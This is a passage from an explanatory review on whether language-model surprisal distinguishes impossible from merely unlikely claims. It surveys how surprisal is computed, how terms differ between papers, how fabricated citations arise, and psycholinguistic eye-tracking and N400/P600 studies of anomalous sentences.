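# Does language model surprisal separate impossible claims from merely unlikely ones?

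## What do surprisal, impossibility and fabrication mean?

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it. Linguists and psychologists compute it with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which assign a probability to any piece of text. A word that makes a sentence nonsensical tends to get a low probability and so a high surprisal. Surprisal might therefore distinguish impossible events from merely unlikely ones. If so, it might also help detect when language models make things up. Both uses depend on distinctions that research papers draw differently, often using conflicting terms.

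### From probabilities to bits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that may be whole words or parts of words. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of "probability", which a model may handle as "prob" followed by "ability". At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a last step called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so even an absurd continuation gets some probability, and no special value marks a continuation as impossible.

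The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with probability 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits, and a word a thousand times less probable than that has only about 20. Some papers use natural logarithms, which shrink every value by the same factor and don't affect comparisons.

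Surprisal concerns text, and text doesn't report events in proportion to how often they happen. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, contrasts "a person breathing" with "a person dying". Breathing is far more common, but people write more about dying because breathing is rarely worth reporting. Plausibility, meaning how likely people judge the event itself to be, therefore differs from surprisal, though the two are often correlated.

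### One word, a sum or a mean

The formula above scores a single word. In experiments this is usually the critical word, the one that makes the test sentence probable, improbable or impossible. If the model splits that word into several tokens, its surprisal is the sum over the pieces. (Even this is easy to get slightly wrong. Pimentel and Meister found that many recent studies had miscalculated word probabilities for models, the GPT family among them, whose tokens mark where words begin. Correcting the error shifted the measured effects in two earlier analyses but left their conclusions standing.)

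Other studies score the whole sentence by adding up the surprisals of all its tokens. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) and *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) do this for left-to-right models. When two sentences are identical up to the critical word, the earlier terms cancel, and the sums differ only in the surprisals of the critical word and whatever follows it. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) instead uses the mean surprisal per token over the words that complete a phrase, so that a completion does not score badly just for being long.

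Summing a word's token surprisals can give the opposite result from averaging them. Suppose a model is completing the phrase "baking a cake inside". In this example, the figures are invented and the article before the noun is ignored. "Freezer" is one token with probability 1/1,024, while "airfryer" splits into "air" at 1/512, "fry" at 1/8 and "er" at 1/2. The freezer scores 10 bits. The airfryer scores 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 bits as a sum, but only about 4.3 bits as a mean. Baking a cake inside a freezer, the impossible event, is therefore less surprising than baking one inside an airfryer by the sum, but more than twice as surprising by the mean.

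Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, compared verb forms such as "admires", which their models split into two tokens, with "admire", which is one. After the early stages of training, mean surprisal was always lower for the two-token form, whether or not it agreed with its subject. A likely reason is that the second half of a word is easy to predict from the first, which lowers the average. Summed surprisal has the opposite bias and favours the shorter member of a pair, as *Under the Influence* (2026) notes. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports both scores for this reason, which seems sensible wherever the critical words differ in length.

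### Five kinds of claim

In an example from Hu, Sosa and Ullman, baking a cake inside an oven is probable, meaning possible and commonplace. Baking one inside an airfryer is improbable, at least by their coding. Baking one inside a freezer is physically impossible. A sentence describing this makes sense, and a reader can imagine a world where it happens, but it would break a law of nature in ours.

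"The laptop bought the teacher" fails in another way, because buying requires a living buyer. Linguists call such a sentence a selectional violation, because it breaks what its verb requires of the nouns around it. "Baking a cake inside a sigh" is also a selectional violation, because it puts an abstract thing where the phrase needs a concrete one.

The remaining kind of claim is false but possible, such as "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Kalai, an AI researcher, was born in autumn. The claim isn't odd, since people are born on 3 July every year, and only a record of his birth can show that it is wrong.

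Oven, airfryer, freezer and sigh form a rough scale of departure from ordinary life. A possible but false claim can fall anywhere on the possible half of that scale, because its falsity depends on what actually happened. Impossible claims are also false when taken literally, but a reader can usually tell without looking anything up.

The borders between some of these categories are unclear. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that "washing your hair with a rainbow" might violate either a fact about the world or the verb's requirement for a liquid. Many selectional violations can also make sense when read figuratively. Psychologists use a broader label, the world-knowledge anomaly, for a sentence that meets its verb's requirements but conflicts with what people know about the world. This label covers the freezer example, but also milder oddities that break no law of nature.

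The word "impossible" causes worse confusion because papers use it differently. Kauf and colleagues use it for sentences like the one about the laptop, as do Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. Hu and colleagues, and later Lepori and colleagues, use it only for cases like the freezer example and call selectional violations "inconceivable".

| Kind of claim | Kauf and colleagues | Michaelov and colleagues | Hu and colleagues; Lepori and colleagues |
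|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | likely | typical | probable |
| Improbable | unlikely | atypical but possible | improbable |
| Physically impossible | no separate label | no separate label | impossible |
| Selectional violation | impossible | impossible | inconceivable |
| False but possible | no label | no label | no label |

So two papers can both report on "impossible versus improbable" but test different things. Lepori and colleagues reuse sentences from Kauf and colleagues but relabel the impossible ones as inconceivable. Michaelov and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied only one type of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing fills a role that needs a living one, so their results apply directly to examples like a laptop buying a teacher, and only indirectly to examples like a cake in a freezer.

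### Pairs, rankings and probes

Most of these studies use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Michaelov and colleagues, for instance, compare "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" with the same sentence ending in "stamp". A model passes if it assigns the possible sentence a higher probability, so it would pass half the time by guessing.

Researchers compare sentences in pairs because raw probabilities reflect too many things at once. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as the product of two influences: how likely anyone is to express that message, and whether the wording follows the rules of grammar. The first can outweigh the second. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a higher surprisal to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect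 "The moon emerge", presumably because Earth has only one moon. A good grammatical pair holds the message constant, but a pair about impossibility cannot, because changing doctor to stamp changes the message. Researchers can keep the frame of the sentence the same, but they must deal separately with how common each word is and with its relatedness to the context, meaning how closely its meaning is associated with the words around it.

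Comparing paired sentences is also easier than fact-checking, because a fact-checker has a single sentence and no matching true one to compare it with. The same paper predicted that probability would separate good sentences from bad ones poorly without the pairing, and tests on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs supported this prediction.

For single sentences, the usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three false claims scores of 12, 9 and 7, and two true claims scores of 8 and 5. The false claim scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC measures only ranking. A detector still needs a cut-off to flag claims, and where false claims are rare,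 even a good detector may flag more true claims than false ones.

A language model computes probabilities last, and the stages before that may hold a cleaner signal. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. Kauf and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer to tell plausible sentences from implausible ones. They put both versions of a sentence in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe couldn't score well on a sentence because it had been trained on the other version. A successful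 probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

### Why fabrications look ordinary

A model fabricates when it states invented content as fact. Fabrication is one form of hallucination, a looser term that also covers slips such as miscounting the letters in a word. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of hallucination, which begins "a plausible but false or misleading response", so plausibility is part of the meaning. Kalai and colleagues also include plausibility in their mathematics. They divide a set of plausible strings into valid ones and errors, so every error is plausible by construction.

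"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its simplest example. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked three times for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, all equally well formed. A model that had no information about the person and spread its probability evenly over the year would give every date, including the right one, a surprisal of about 8.5 bits. The even spread might show that the model is guessing, but surprisal would not distinguish the right date from the wrong ones.

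Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound using what is in effect a surprisal threshold. They classify a string as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. They prove that a base model, one trained only to predict text, will generate errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges strings. The classifier can do well where facts follow a pattern, but birthdays don't follow one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the expected rate of invented birthdays is at least a fifth.

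A model can invent a citation in much the same way as a date. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, describe models combining real author names, plausible titles and well-known venues in the standard reference format. The 13 models they tested invented between 14% and 95% of the citations they produced. Earlier work reviewed in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found real names attached to fictitious titles, which a reader will not catch at a glance. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) counts citing a real paper with the wrong authors, year or venue as a separate failure.

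A fabricated reference describes a paper that nobody wrote but somebody could have, so it breaks no law of nature and no verb's requirements. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references against bibliographic databases and estimated that 146,932 invented ones entered four large collections of papers in 2025. In a sample of biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. This is weak evidence that the references were plausible, since 76.7% of the reviewers surveyed by Xu and colleagues do not check references thoroughly. The names in the invented references are better evidence. Real authors credited in them had on average 68.8% more publications than authors credited in comparable genuine references. Famous names are common in text, so parts of a fabricated citation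 may well be less surprising than the corresponding parts of a correct but obscure one.

We therefore need to ask separately whether surprisal distinguishes impossible events, of either sort, from improbable ones, and whether a signal that did so would catch fabrications, which typically describe something possible.

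## Do readers react differently to impossible and unlikely events?

Most people, when asked, can say that a laptop cannot buy a teacher and that baking a cake in an airfryer is merely unusual. It is harder to find out whether they register such differences in the fraction of a second they spend reading each word. Psychologists have tried to do so by recording eye movements and brain activity as people read sentences with one odd word. Surprisal is also measured word by word, so these experiments are its natural human comparison.

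Psychologists disagree about when readers use their general knowledge of the world. Some hold that readers first check whether each word meets the verb's requirements and use general knowledge only afterwards. "Blackmail" requires a person as its victim, so "blackmail the spaghetti" would fail this check at once, while an unlikely human victim would pass it and cause difficulty later. On this view, readers should react earlier, or differently, to selectional violations like the spaghetti example than to improbable events. Others hold that readers use everything they know about who does what to whom from the start, in which case both should produce the same reaction, differing only in strength.

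### What the instruments record

An eye tracker records where a reader looks and for how long, as the eyes jump through the text and rest on most words for roughly a quarter of a second. The first rest on a word is called the first fixation, and its length is the earliest sign of trouble. *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* (Vela-Candelas, Català and Demestre, 2022) defines three further measures. First-pass time adds up the fixations on a word before the eyes leave it. Regression-path time runs until the eyes move on to the right, so it includes any return to earlier text. Total time also includes later visits to the word. A longer first fixation means the reader had trouble with the word immediately, while an increase only in regression-path or total time means the trouble came later.

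Self-paced reading is a cheaper method. Readers press a button to reveal each word, and a computer times the presses. Readers settle into a rhythm, so the slowdown caused by a difficult word often appears on the next word.

Brain studies record voltage from electrodes on the scalp and average it over many sentences, measuring time from when the critical word appears. The N400 is a negative wave that begins about 250 milliseconds after the word and peaks at around 400. Most words produce one, and researchers compare its size between words. Mankowitz (2023), in *Category Mistakes Electrified*, gives the classic example "He spread the warm bread with socks", where "socks" produces a larger N400 than "butter". But "hour" also produces a larger N400 than "month" in the sensible sentence "The bill was due at the end of the hour", so a large N400 doesn't necessarily mean that a sentence is nonsense.

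Researchers measure how expected a word is by asking people to complete the sentence. The share of people who supply that word is its cloze probability, a human counterpart to the probability a language model computes. The N400 is the brain response most like surprisal because it shrinks as cloze probability rises.

A late positivity may follow, starting at about 600 milliseconds. At the back of the head it is called the P600, and researchers first linked it to grammatical errors. Another late positivity, at the front of the head, tends to follow words that make sense but violate a strong expectation. Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood (2018), in *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading*, cite a review of about 60 studies that interprets the P600 as a sign of reanalysis, in which the reader goes back over a sentence that has gone wrong.

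As Mankowitz notes, scalp electrodes detect only large groups of neurons that are active together and suitably arranged, so two words may produce the same trace even if the brain processed them differently. Paczynski and Kuperberg (2012), in *Multiple influences of semantic memory on sentence processing*, add that the N400 and the P600 have opposite signs and overlap on the scalp, so a positivity that starts early can hide an N400.

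### Evidence from eye movements

The best early support for the verb-first view came from eye tracking. In *The Effect of Plausibility on Eye Movements in Reading*, Rayner, Warren and colleagues (2004) had people read sentences about someone using an implement. The critical word named a likely object of the action, an unlikely one, or an inappropriate one, such as "carrots" in a sentence about inflating something with a pump. Inappropriate objects disrupted reading immediately, while unlikely ones disrupted it later.

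In 2007, Warren and McConnell compared readers' responses to ordinary, unlikely and impossible sentences, which Vela-Candelas and colleagues reproduce. In the ordinary version, a man used a strainer to drain the thin spaghetti. In the unlikely version he used a blow-dryer to dry it, and in the impossible version he used a photo to blackmail it. Readers' first fixation on the critical words was longer in the impossible version. The unlikely version caused no immediate delay, but it affected later measures, including the time readers spent going back over earlier text. Paczynski and Kuperberg add that the impossible version continued to disrupt reading after readers had moved past the spaghetti, while the unlikely version did not. Warren and McConnell concluded that readers give a verb's requirements priority over other knowledge.

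Another possible explanation is that "spaghetti" is very unexpected after "blackmail", and readers slow down for unexpected words whether or not they make sense. Haeuser and Kray (2022), in *How odd*, point out that eye-tracking studies of this kind did not consistently control for predictability, which their own experiment did. Eighty German speakers read sentences such as "Since Anne is afraid of spiders, she doesn't like going down into the", which ended in "basement", "garden" or "moon". Hardly anybody would predict either of the last two. Readers slowed down at the noun itself when "garden" replaced "basement", but "moon" slowed them more than "garden" only after the noun.

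This result is the opposite of what the verb-first view predicts, but the comparison is imperfect. Self-paced reading tends to delay effects until the next word, and these sentences, unlike the spaghetti sentences, made one ending highly predictable. Most of the deeply implausible endings were selectional violations ("baptize the oil"). The rest were physically impossible, like putting a bottle of wine into a mirror, so the result applies to a mixture of the two.

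Matsuki and colleagues supplied the main counter-evidence in 2011. In their sentences, Donna used a hose or some shampoo to wash her filthy car or her filthy hair. Washing a car with shampoo is odd, but it breaks no requirement of the verb "wash". Vela-Candelas and colleagues report that the odd pairings still lengthened readers' first fixation on "car" or "hair", a measure that Warren and McConnell had found sensitive only to selectional violations. Each noun appeared in both an ordinary and an odd sentence, so differences between the nouns cannot explain the result.

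Vela-Candelas and colleagues then tried a weaker context. Their Spanish sentences had a journalist or a terrorist either interview or kidnap a man called Pedro. First-pass time on the verb was almost the same for typical and untypical pairings, at 342 and 351 milliseconds. Untypical pairings increased regression-path time from 508 to 528 milliseconds and total time from 671 to 778. They took this as evidence that world knowledge acts quickly, since the effect appeared before readers moved on from the verb. But Warren and McConnell also found the blow-dryer's effect in regressions and called it a delay, so the Spanish result fits either view. Together with the hose and shampoo results, it suggests that world knowledge acts earlier when the context points more firmly to a particular kind of word.

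### White trains and sour trains

In 2004, Hagoort and colleagues used brain recordings to argue that readers use all their knowledge at once. Their Dutch participants read the true sentence "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded", or a version with "white" or "sour" in place of "yellow". The "white" version is false but possible, like most fabrications. The "sour" version is a selectional violation, because the adjective applies to things with a taste.

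Both "white" and "sour" produced an N400 effect. According to Mankowitz, the two effects began and peaked at the same time and were similar in size and position on the scalp, although the effect for "sour" was slightly larger. Hagoort and colleagues concluded that readers retrieve word meanings and facts about the world together. Dudschig and colleagues later found a similar result with sentences like "Zebras are stripy", "Ladybirds are stripy" and "Journeys are stripy". These all end in the same word, so the result can't be due to irrelevant differences between final words, as it might be with "white" and "sour".

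Martin, Garcia and colleagues (2014), in *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*, suspected that strong expectations had hidden a difference, because some of Hagoort's sentences allowed only one ending. "The fall of the Berlin Wall reunited" leads to "Germany", so "Vietnam" and "gravity" are both jarring because they are not "Germany". Martin and colleagues therefore used sentences with many acceptable continuations, such as "In a jewellery store one can buy bracelets and rings". They replaced "bracelets" with "croissants" in the false version and with "brains" in the version meant to be semantically ill-formed. Eighteen English speakers took part, and afterwards each marked the sentences as true, false or unknown so that the analysis could use that person's own beliefs.

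Brain responses to the ill-formed sentences diverged from responses to the true ones about 150 milliseconds after the critical word, in an early positive wave called the P2. Responses to the false sentences diverged only at about 350 milliseconds. In the N400 that followed, the ill-formed sentences produced the largest response, the false ones a smaller response and the true ones the smallest. Martin and colleagues took this as evidence that readers check a sentence in two stages, first for literal meaning and about 200 milliseconds later for truth.

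The test sentences weaken that conclusion. Some are clear selectional violations ("Everest is a studious and tall mountain"), but the verb "buy" allows brains as its object, and some butchers sell them. Similarly, a sentence about a child who starts "to bark" before the age of eight describes silly behavior but breaks no rule of language. The critical words in the ill-formed set may instead all be only distantly related to the topic. Martin and colleagues concede that relatedness could explain why the N400 differed between the two kinds of sentence, though they think the P2 reflects something else.

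The sentences that participants marked as unknown also don't fit the two-stage account well. Someone who doesn't follow football may not know whether Maradona was a goalkeeper, but the claim is well formed and should pass a check on literal meaning. Yet these sentences reduced the P2 over the front of the head about as much as the ill-formed ones did. Their N400 did not differ reliably from that of true sentences. There were only about 11 such trials per person, so neither result is secure. If the N400 result is right, though, a reader's brain reacts to a false but possible claim only when the reader knows it is false, and a fabrication about an unfamiliar subject would cause no reaction.

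### Drummers, gravediggers and coffins

Paczynski and Kuperberg independently varied whether a noun was related to the sentence's topic and whether it met the verb's requirements. They wrote a sentence around each of 120 verbs that need a living agent. In one, a pianist plays his music while "the bass was strummed by the guitarist". They then replaced the guitarist with a drummer, a gravedigger, a drum or a coffin. The drummer and the drum fit the musical topic, and the drummer and the gravedigger could strum a bass. Twenty people read the sentences and judged whether each made sense. A separate group had rated how likely the events were, from 1 to 7.

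| Agent | Fits the topic? | Kind of event | Plausibility (1–7) | N400 effect | Late positivity (P600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guitarist | yes | ordinary | 6.3 | baseline | baseline |
| drummer | yes | unlikely | 2.4 | no reliable effect | none |
| gravedigger | no | unlikely | 2.2 | yes | none |
| drum | yes | selectional violation | 1.8 | yes | yes |
| coffin | no | selectional violation | 1.3 | yes, same as drum | yes |

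*Ratings are averages over all the sentences of each type.*

The N400 did not follow plausibility. Raters found the drummer sentences almost as unlikely as the gravedigger sentences, but only the gravedigger sentences produced a clear N400. Readers' acceptance of the drummer sentences does not explain the difference, because they rejected 79% of them and the analysis left out the ones they accepted. A word can therefore produce almost no N400 even when the reader judges it senseless a moment later.

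Relatedness did not reduce the N400 for lifeless agents, since the drum and the coffin produced equal N400s. Only these two produced a late positivity, which was the same size for both. Paczynski and Kuperberg concluded that the brain distinguishes what a verb requires from what usually happens, and that impossibility triggers the late positivity. This is the strongest brain evidence for treating selectional violations as a separate kind of problem.

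The early part of the recordings suggests otherwise. Between 150 and 250 milliseconds, roughly when the P2 occurs, "gravedigger" produced a smaller positive wave than "guitarist". "Drum" did not, and "coffin" did so only along the midline of the scalp. If this early difference reflected a check on verb requirements, "drum" should have produced it and "gravedigger" should not have. Relatedness explains the pattern better, and may well also explain the P2 effect that Martin and colleagues found.

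Later work has also challenged the main result. Haeuser and Kray list a 2021 study by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues as conflicting evidence on the late positivity. In that study, which used the same design, relatedness reduced the N400 to lifeless agents as well as living ones. If that result holds, a verb's requirements don't block the topic's influence.

Nearly all of this work concerns one requirement, that a noun be living or lifeless, and evidence from other languages is mixed on whether this requirement is special. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* cites a Polish experiment as a counterexample. In one of the experiment's stories, a grandmother knits a scarf, a medicine or an employee. Neither the medicine nor the employee can be knitted, but only the employee breaks the requirement that the object be lifeless. *Predicting coarse-grained semantic features in language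 comprehension* describes an experiment with Chinese classifiers, words that come before a noun and restrict what it can be. Nouns that did not fit their classifier produced a larger N400. The N400 was larger still when the noun also mismatched the classifier in being living or lifeless, but only if the classifier called for something living.

### Impossible words and barely possible ones

In these designs the impossible sentences were also the least plausible. Quante and colleagues tried to compare impossible events with possible ones that were nearly as absurd. They wrote 150 short German stories that each led readers to expect a particular noun, and gave each story three endings. In one story, a doctor X-rays Alice's broken leg and puts it in a cast (expected), a wheelchair (unexpected but fairly plausible) or a bird (anomalous). Eight raters judged whether each event could happen in real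 life. They rated 105 of the anomalous endings impossible and 45 possible but strange. In one of the possible endings, Luisa wants to save space in her small room and buys a pig at the shop.

The N400 increased in steps from expected words to unexpected ones to anomalous ones, but it was almost equal for impossible and possible anomalies. It averaged −2.82 microvolts for the impossible ones and −3.01 for the possible ones, so the possible ones had, if anything, the slightly larger response. The late positivity at the back of the head was also almost equal, at 3.16 microvolts for impossible anomalies and 2.95 for possible ones, although Quante and colleagues had predicted that only impossible endings would produce it. They also found no differences in the P2.

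Strange but possible endings, unlike impossible ones, produced a positivity at the front of the head similar to that of merely unexpected words. This only hints at a difference, because the direct comparison between the two kinds of anomaly was not significant (p = 0.068). The nouns in the two groups also differed in length and frequency, and when Quante and colleagues accounted for several such properties, only word length reliably predicted the voltage.

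Readers may still be able to tell impossible events from unlikely ones, since each of the 32 participants saw at most 17 possible anomalies, too few to detect a small difference. The raters also gave these events an average of only 2.0 on a four-point scale of possibility, so "possible" here means something like "just about possible". But the experiment should have detected any large, automatic reaction to impossibility, and it found none.

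### How each side explains the other's results

Supporters of the verb-first view can accept that "white" and "sour" produced similar N400s in the train sentences. Both checks may be under way by 400 milliseconds, so a difference in their starting times would have to appear earlier. The result for the sentence about Donna's shampoo is harder for them to explain, because on their view a violation of world knowledge alone should not affect the first fixation. They could argue that "shampoo" and "wash" together had already led readers to expect hair, and that the slow first fixation reflects a failed prediction. But this concedes most of the argument, since the prediction came from world knowledge.

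The all-at-once side has to explain why blackmailing spaghetti slowed readers sooner than blow-drying it. Its best answer comes from researchers who, as Vela-Candelas and colleagues put it, define verb requirements as abstractions over world knowledge. People have come across many blackmail victims in stories and news reports, and every one was a person or a group of people, so the most reliable thing they know about blackmail is that its victims are human. A word that contradicts this clashes with all their experience, whereas a blow-dryer used on pasta clashes with only some of it. On this account, readers react sooner to a selectional violation because it is a stronger violation of the same kind.

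The two positions are therefore hard to tell apart by timing alone. Even Paczynski and Kuperberg, who argue for a distinction, say that the requirement for a living agent is by definition part of what people know about events. Better evidence for a separate process would be a response that only selectional violations produce, or one that relatedness and context cannot alter. The late positivity seemed specific to selectional violations until Quante and colleagues found it for a pig from a shop, which violates no selectional restriction. Studies have tested relatedness and context separately.

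### When the topic hides the problem

The drummer example fits a wider pattern. Paczynski and Kuperberg cite several experiments, including one by Metusalem and colleagues in 2012, in which an anomalous word produced a smaller N400 because it belonged to the same general scenario as the rest of the text. In those cases the word violated what readers knew about events. It is less clear whether fitting the scenario also reduces the N400 for true selectional violations.

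Experiments on verbs at first suggested that readers react very differently to impossible and unlikely events. *The Relation between Thematic Role Computing and Semantic Relatedness Processing* describes one by Kuperberg and colleagues, which compared "at breakfast the boys would eat" with two anomalous versions. The possible but unlikely version, in which the boys "would plant" at breakfast, produced a strong N400 and a small late positivity. The impossible version, in which "the eggs would eat", produced a strong late positivity and no N400 effect.

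Kim and Osterhout offered an explanation in 2005, based on sentences like "The hearty meals were devouring". They argued that meals and devouring go together so well that the reader briefly takes the sentence to mean that somebody devoured the meals. The grammar then contradicts this reading, and the conflict produces the late positivity. In support, they found that "The dusty tabletops were devouring", which has no such plausible reading, produced a larger N400 and no late positivity.

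That contrast has not held up well. Paczynski and Kuperberg describe a replication with the same sentences in which the tabletops did produce a late positivity, and the difference in N400 was smaller and no longer reliable. Other experiments found a reduced N400 even for unrelated verbs, as when the eggs "would plant". A late positivity can also mask an N400, so part of the missing response may have been present. The topic probably does keep some anomalies from increasing the N400, but the evidence that it does this for selectional violations is weaker than the breakfast sentences suggest.

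Role reversals provide more convincing evidence. Quante and colleagues quote "The cat that from the mice fled", which keeps the word order of the original. Cats can flee, so the subject suits the verb, but the sentence swaps the usual roles of cat and mouse. Paczynski and Kuperberg report that Kolk and colleagues in 2003, and van Herten and colleagues in 2005, found a late positivity but no N400 effect for anomalies whose words were this closely related. The N400 seems to reflect whether cats, mice and fleeing belong together before it reflects who is fleeing from whom. It therefore cannot serve as a pure measure of whether an event could happen. This matters for a comparison with surprisal because a language model also learns which words occur together.

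### When a story makes the impossible normal

A few sentences of fiction can make an impossible event seem normal to readers and an ordinary fact seem wrong. Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) wrote a story about a peanut who sings about a girl he has met. Jiang and Filik (2025) recount in *Expecting the unexpected* that, by the end, readers had no difficulty with the peanut showing affection but did have difficulty with it being salted. Outside the story, a peanut showing affection would be a selectional violation, because affection requires a creature with feelings.

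Readers take longer to accept an impossible event when the context allows strange events in general but hasn't prepared them for that particular one. Warren and colleagues had people read about Harry Potter using a microwave either to heat or to teach some tough bread. Nothing in the books or films prepares readers for him to teach bread. Readers' early fixations were longer for "teach", but later measures showed no difference, perhaps because readers were briefly confused and then attributed the event to magic.

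Cook and Myers found the reverse order when a story gave a weak excuse for an improbable event. In their story, a film's budget is so low that everyone takes on extra jobs, and the actress calls "Action!". Readers read this easily at first but had trouble with it later. Jiang and Filik suggest that a single sentence about an unfamiliar setting gave readers too little information. The two experiments also differ in the kind of anomaly, since "teach the bread" breaks a verb's requirement and an actress calling "Action!" is merely unlikely. A fictional setting may remove the early reaction to an unlikely event but not the early reaction to a selectional violation. That would favour the verb-first view, but two experiments with such different stories cannot settle it, and the peanut result counts against it.

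Jiang and Filik tested dreams, in which anything may happen but nothing in particular has to. When people completed sentences about a dream, they chose somewhat less plausible words than usual but still drew heavily on real-world knowledge. A second group read, one piece at a time, about a dreamer who puts meat and vegetables in the refrigerator or in the wardrobe. Real-world knowledge guided their reading at first, but by the end of the sentence the refrigerator version had become harder to read than the wardrobe version. This was mainly because the plausible word became harder to read, while the implausible one did not become much easier. Readers seem to expect something odd from a dream and to be puzzled when nothing odd happens.

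The N400 is less flexible. In an experiment by Călinescu and colleagues, described by Jiang and Filik, participants read that Magnus either knows or dreams that mosquitoes live off blood or vodka. "Vodka" produced a larger N400 than "blood" whether Magnus knew it or dreamed it. Mentioning a dream is evidently not enough to override what readers know about mosquitoes, the way a whole story overrode what they know about peanuts.

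### One scale or several?

The reader's purpose also changes the result. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke (2026), in *Explaining away the impossible*, repeated much of Haeuser and Kray's design with 38 German speakers, but asked them after each sentence whether the event was possible in principle. This reversed the order of difficulty. People spent longest on unexpected but plausible endings, such as someone who likes to go to work by bike when it rains, and less time on anomalous ones, such as someone who writes his thoughts in his bike every evening. They accepted only 58% of the plausible endings as possible, and fewer than 1% of the anomalous ones. A separate group with unlimited time accepted 84% of the plausible endings. Readers apparently reject impossible sentences quickly but have to think about unlikely ones. Reading time therefore does not rise steadily as events become less possible,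 at least when people are judging possibility.

The late positivity might still depend only on how implausible a sentence is. Paczynski and Kuperberg's raters used a scale from 1 to 7, and Quante's used one from 1 to 5. On a common scale from 0 to 100, the drummer and gravedigger sentences score about 23 and 20 for plausibility, and neither produced a late positivity at the back of the head. The sentences that did produce one score lower: about 13 for the drum, 5 for the coffin, and 3 for Quante's possible anomalies, the group that includes the pig. A threshold between 13 and 20 would fit all five results without reference to verbs or impossibility. However, the raters and instructions differed between the studies, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. The degree of implausibility also wouldn't explain the result for the cat fleeing from the mice, which is hardly more absurd than a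 gravedigger strumming a bass.

Even so, a single graded response cannot account for the human results. The N400 depends on how well a word fits the topic and the reader's expectations, so it barely responds to a word such as "drummer" that fits the topic, even when the reader goes on to reject it. The late positivity at the back of the head follows many severe anomalies and some reversed roles, while the one at the front follows surprises that the reader can still make sense of. These responses differ in timing, scalp position and what affects them. None of them reliably marks an event as impossible, and the best candidate, the late positivity at the back, also follows events that are merely absurd. Eye-tracking evidence leaves a distinct early reaction to selectional violations plausible, but predictability could explain much of it.

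The largest gap in these experiments is their coverage of physically impossible events. Their impossible sentences are mostly selectional violations, and the few that would break a law of nature, such as the wine in the mirror, are grouped with sentences like the one about oil at a baptism. We therefore can't tell from these recordings whether readers treat a cake baking in a freezer more like a laptop buying a teacher or more like a cake baking in an airfryer.

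## Does model surprisal predict how readers react?

According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal. The linguists John Hale and Roger Levy developed the theory in papers published in 2001 and 2008. If they are right, a language model's surprisal should predict the reading times and brain responses that odd sentences produce. But the theory treats effort as a single quantity, whereas odd words can affect either of two brain responses, the N400 and the P600, without affecting the other.

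### From bits to milliseconds

In its simplest form, the theory is a straight line:

$$\text{effort}(w_t) = a \cdot S(w_t) + b$$

The baseline is *b*, and *a* is how much each extra bit of surprisal adds to reading time, in milliseconds, or to the brain response, in microvolts. To test the theory, researchers record people's responses to many words, compute each word's surprisal with a language model, and fit a regression to estimate *a* and *b*. They usually start with a regression that contains only other influences on reading, such as how common each word is, then add surprisal and check whether the fit improves by more than chance would allow. A statistic called chi-square (χ²) measures the improvement, with larger values for larger improvements.

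For impossible events, it matters whether reading effort depends on surprisal or on probability itself. Words with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million differ by about 10 bits of surprisal, but both probabilities are practically zero. If effort depended on probability, readers would react almost identically to the two words. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) found that reading times followed probability rather than surprisal in a self-paced reading experiment with 216 people and in a meta-analysis of eye-tracking studies. They concluded that surprisal theory was wrong. Cotterell (2026) notes in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that a larger analysis in 2024 favoured surprisal instead.

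The N400 seems to lie between the two. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* reports that in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, surprisal raised to the power 0.6 explained everything that surprisal and probability could. On that curve, the first 10 bits of surprisal increase the N400 about twice as much as the next 10. The N400 would therefore still separate very unlikely words from extremely unlikely ones, but by less than surprisal does.

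### A close fit to the N400

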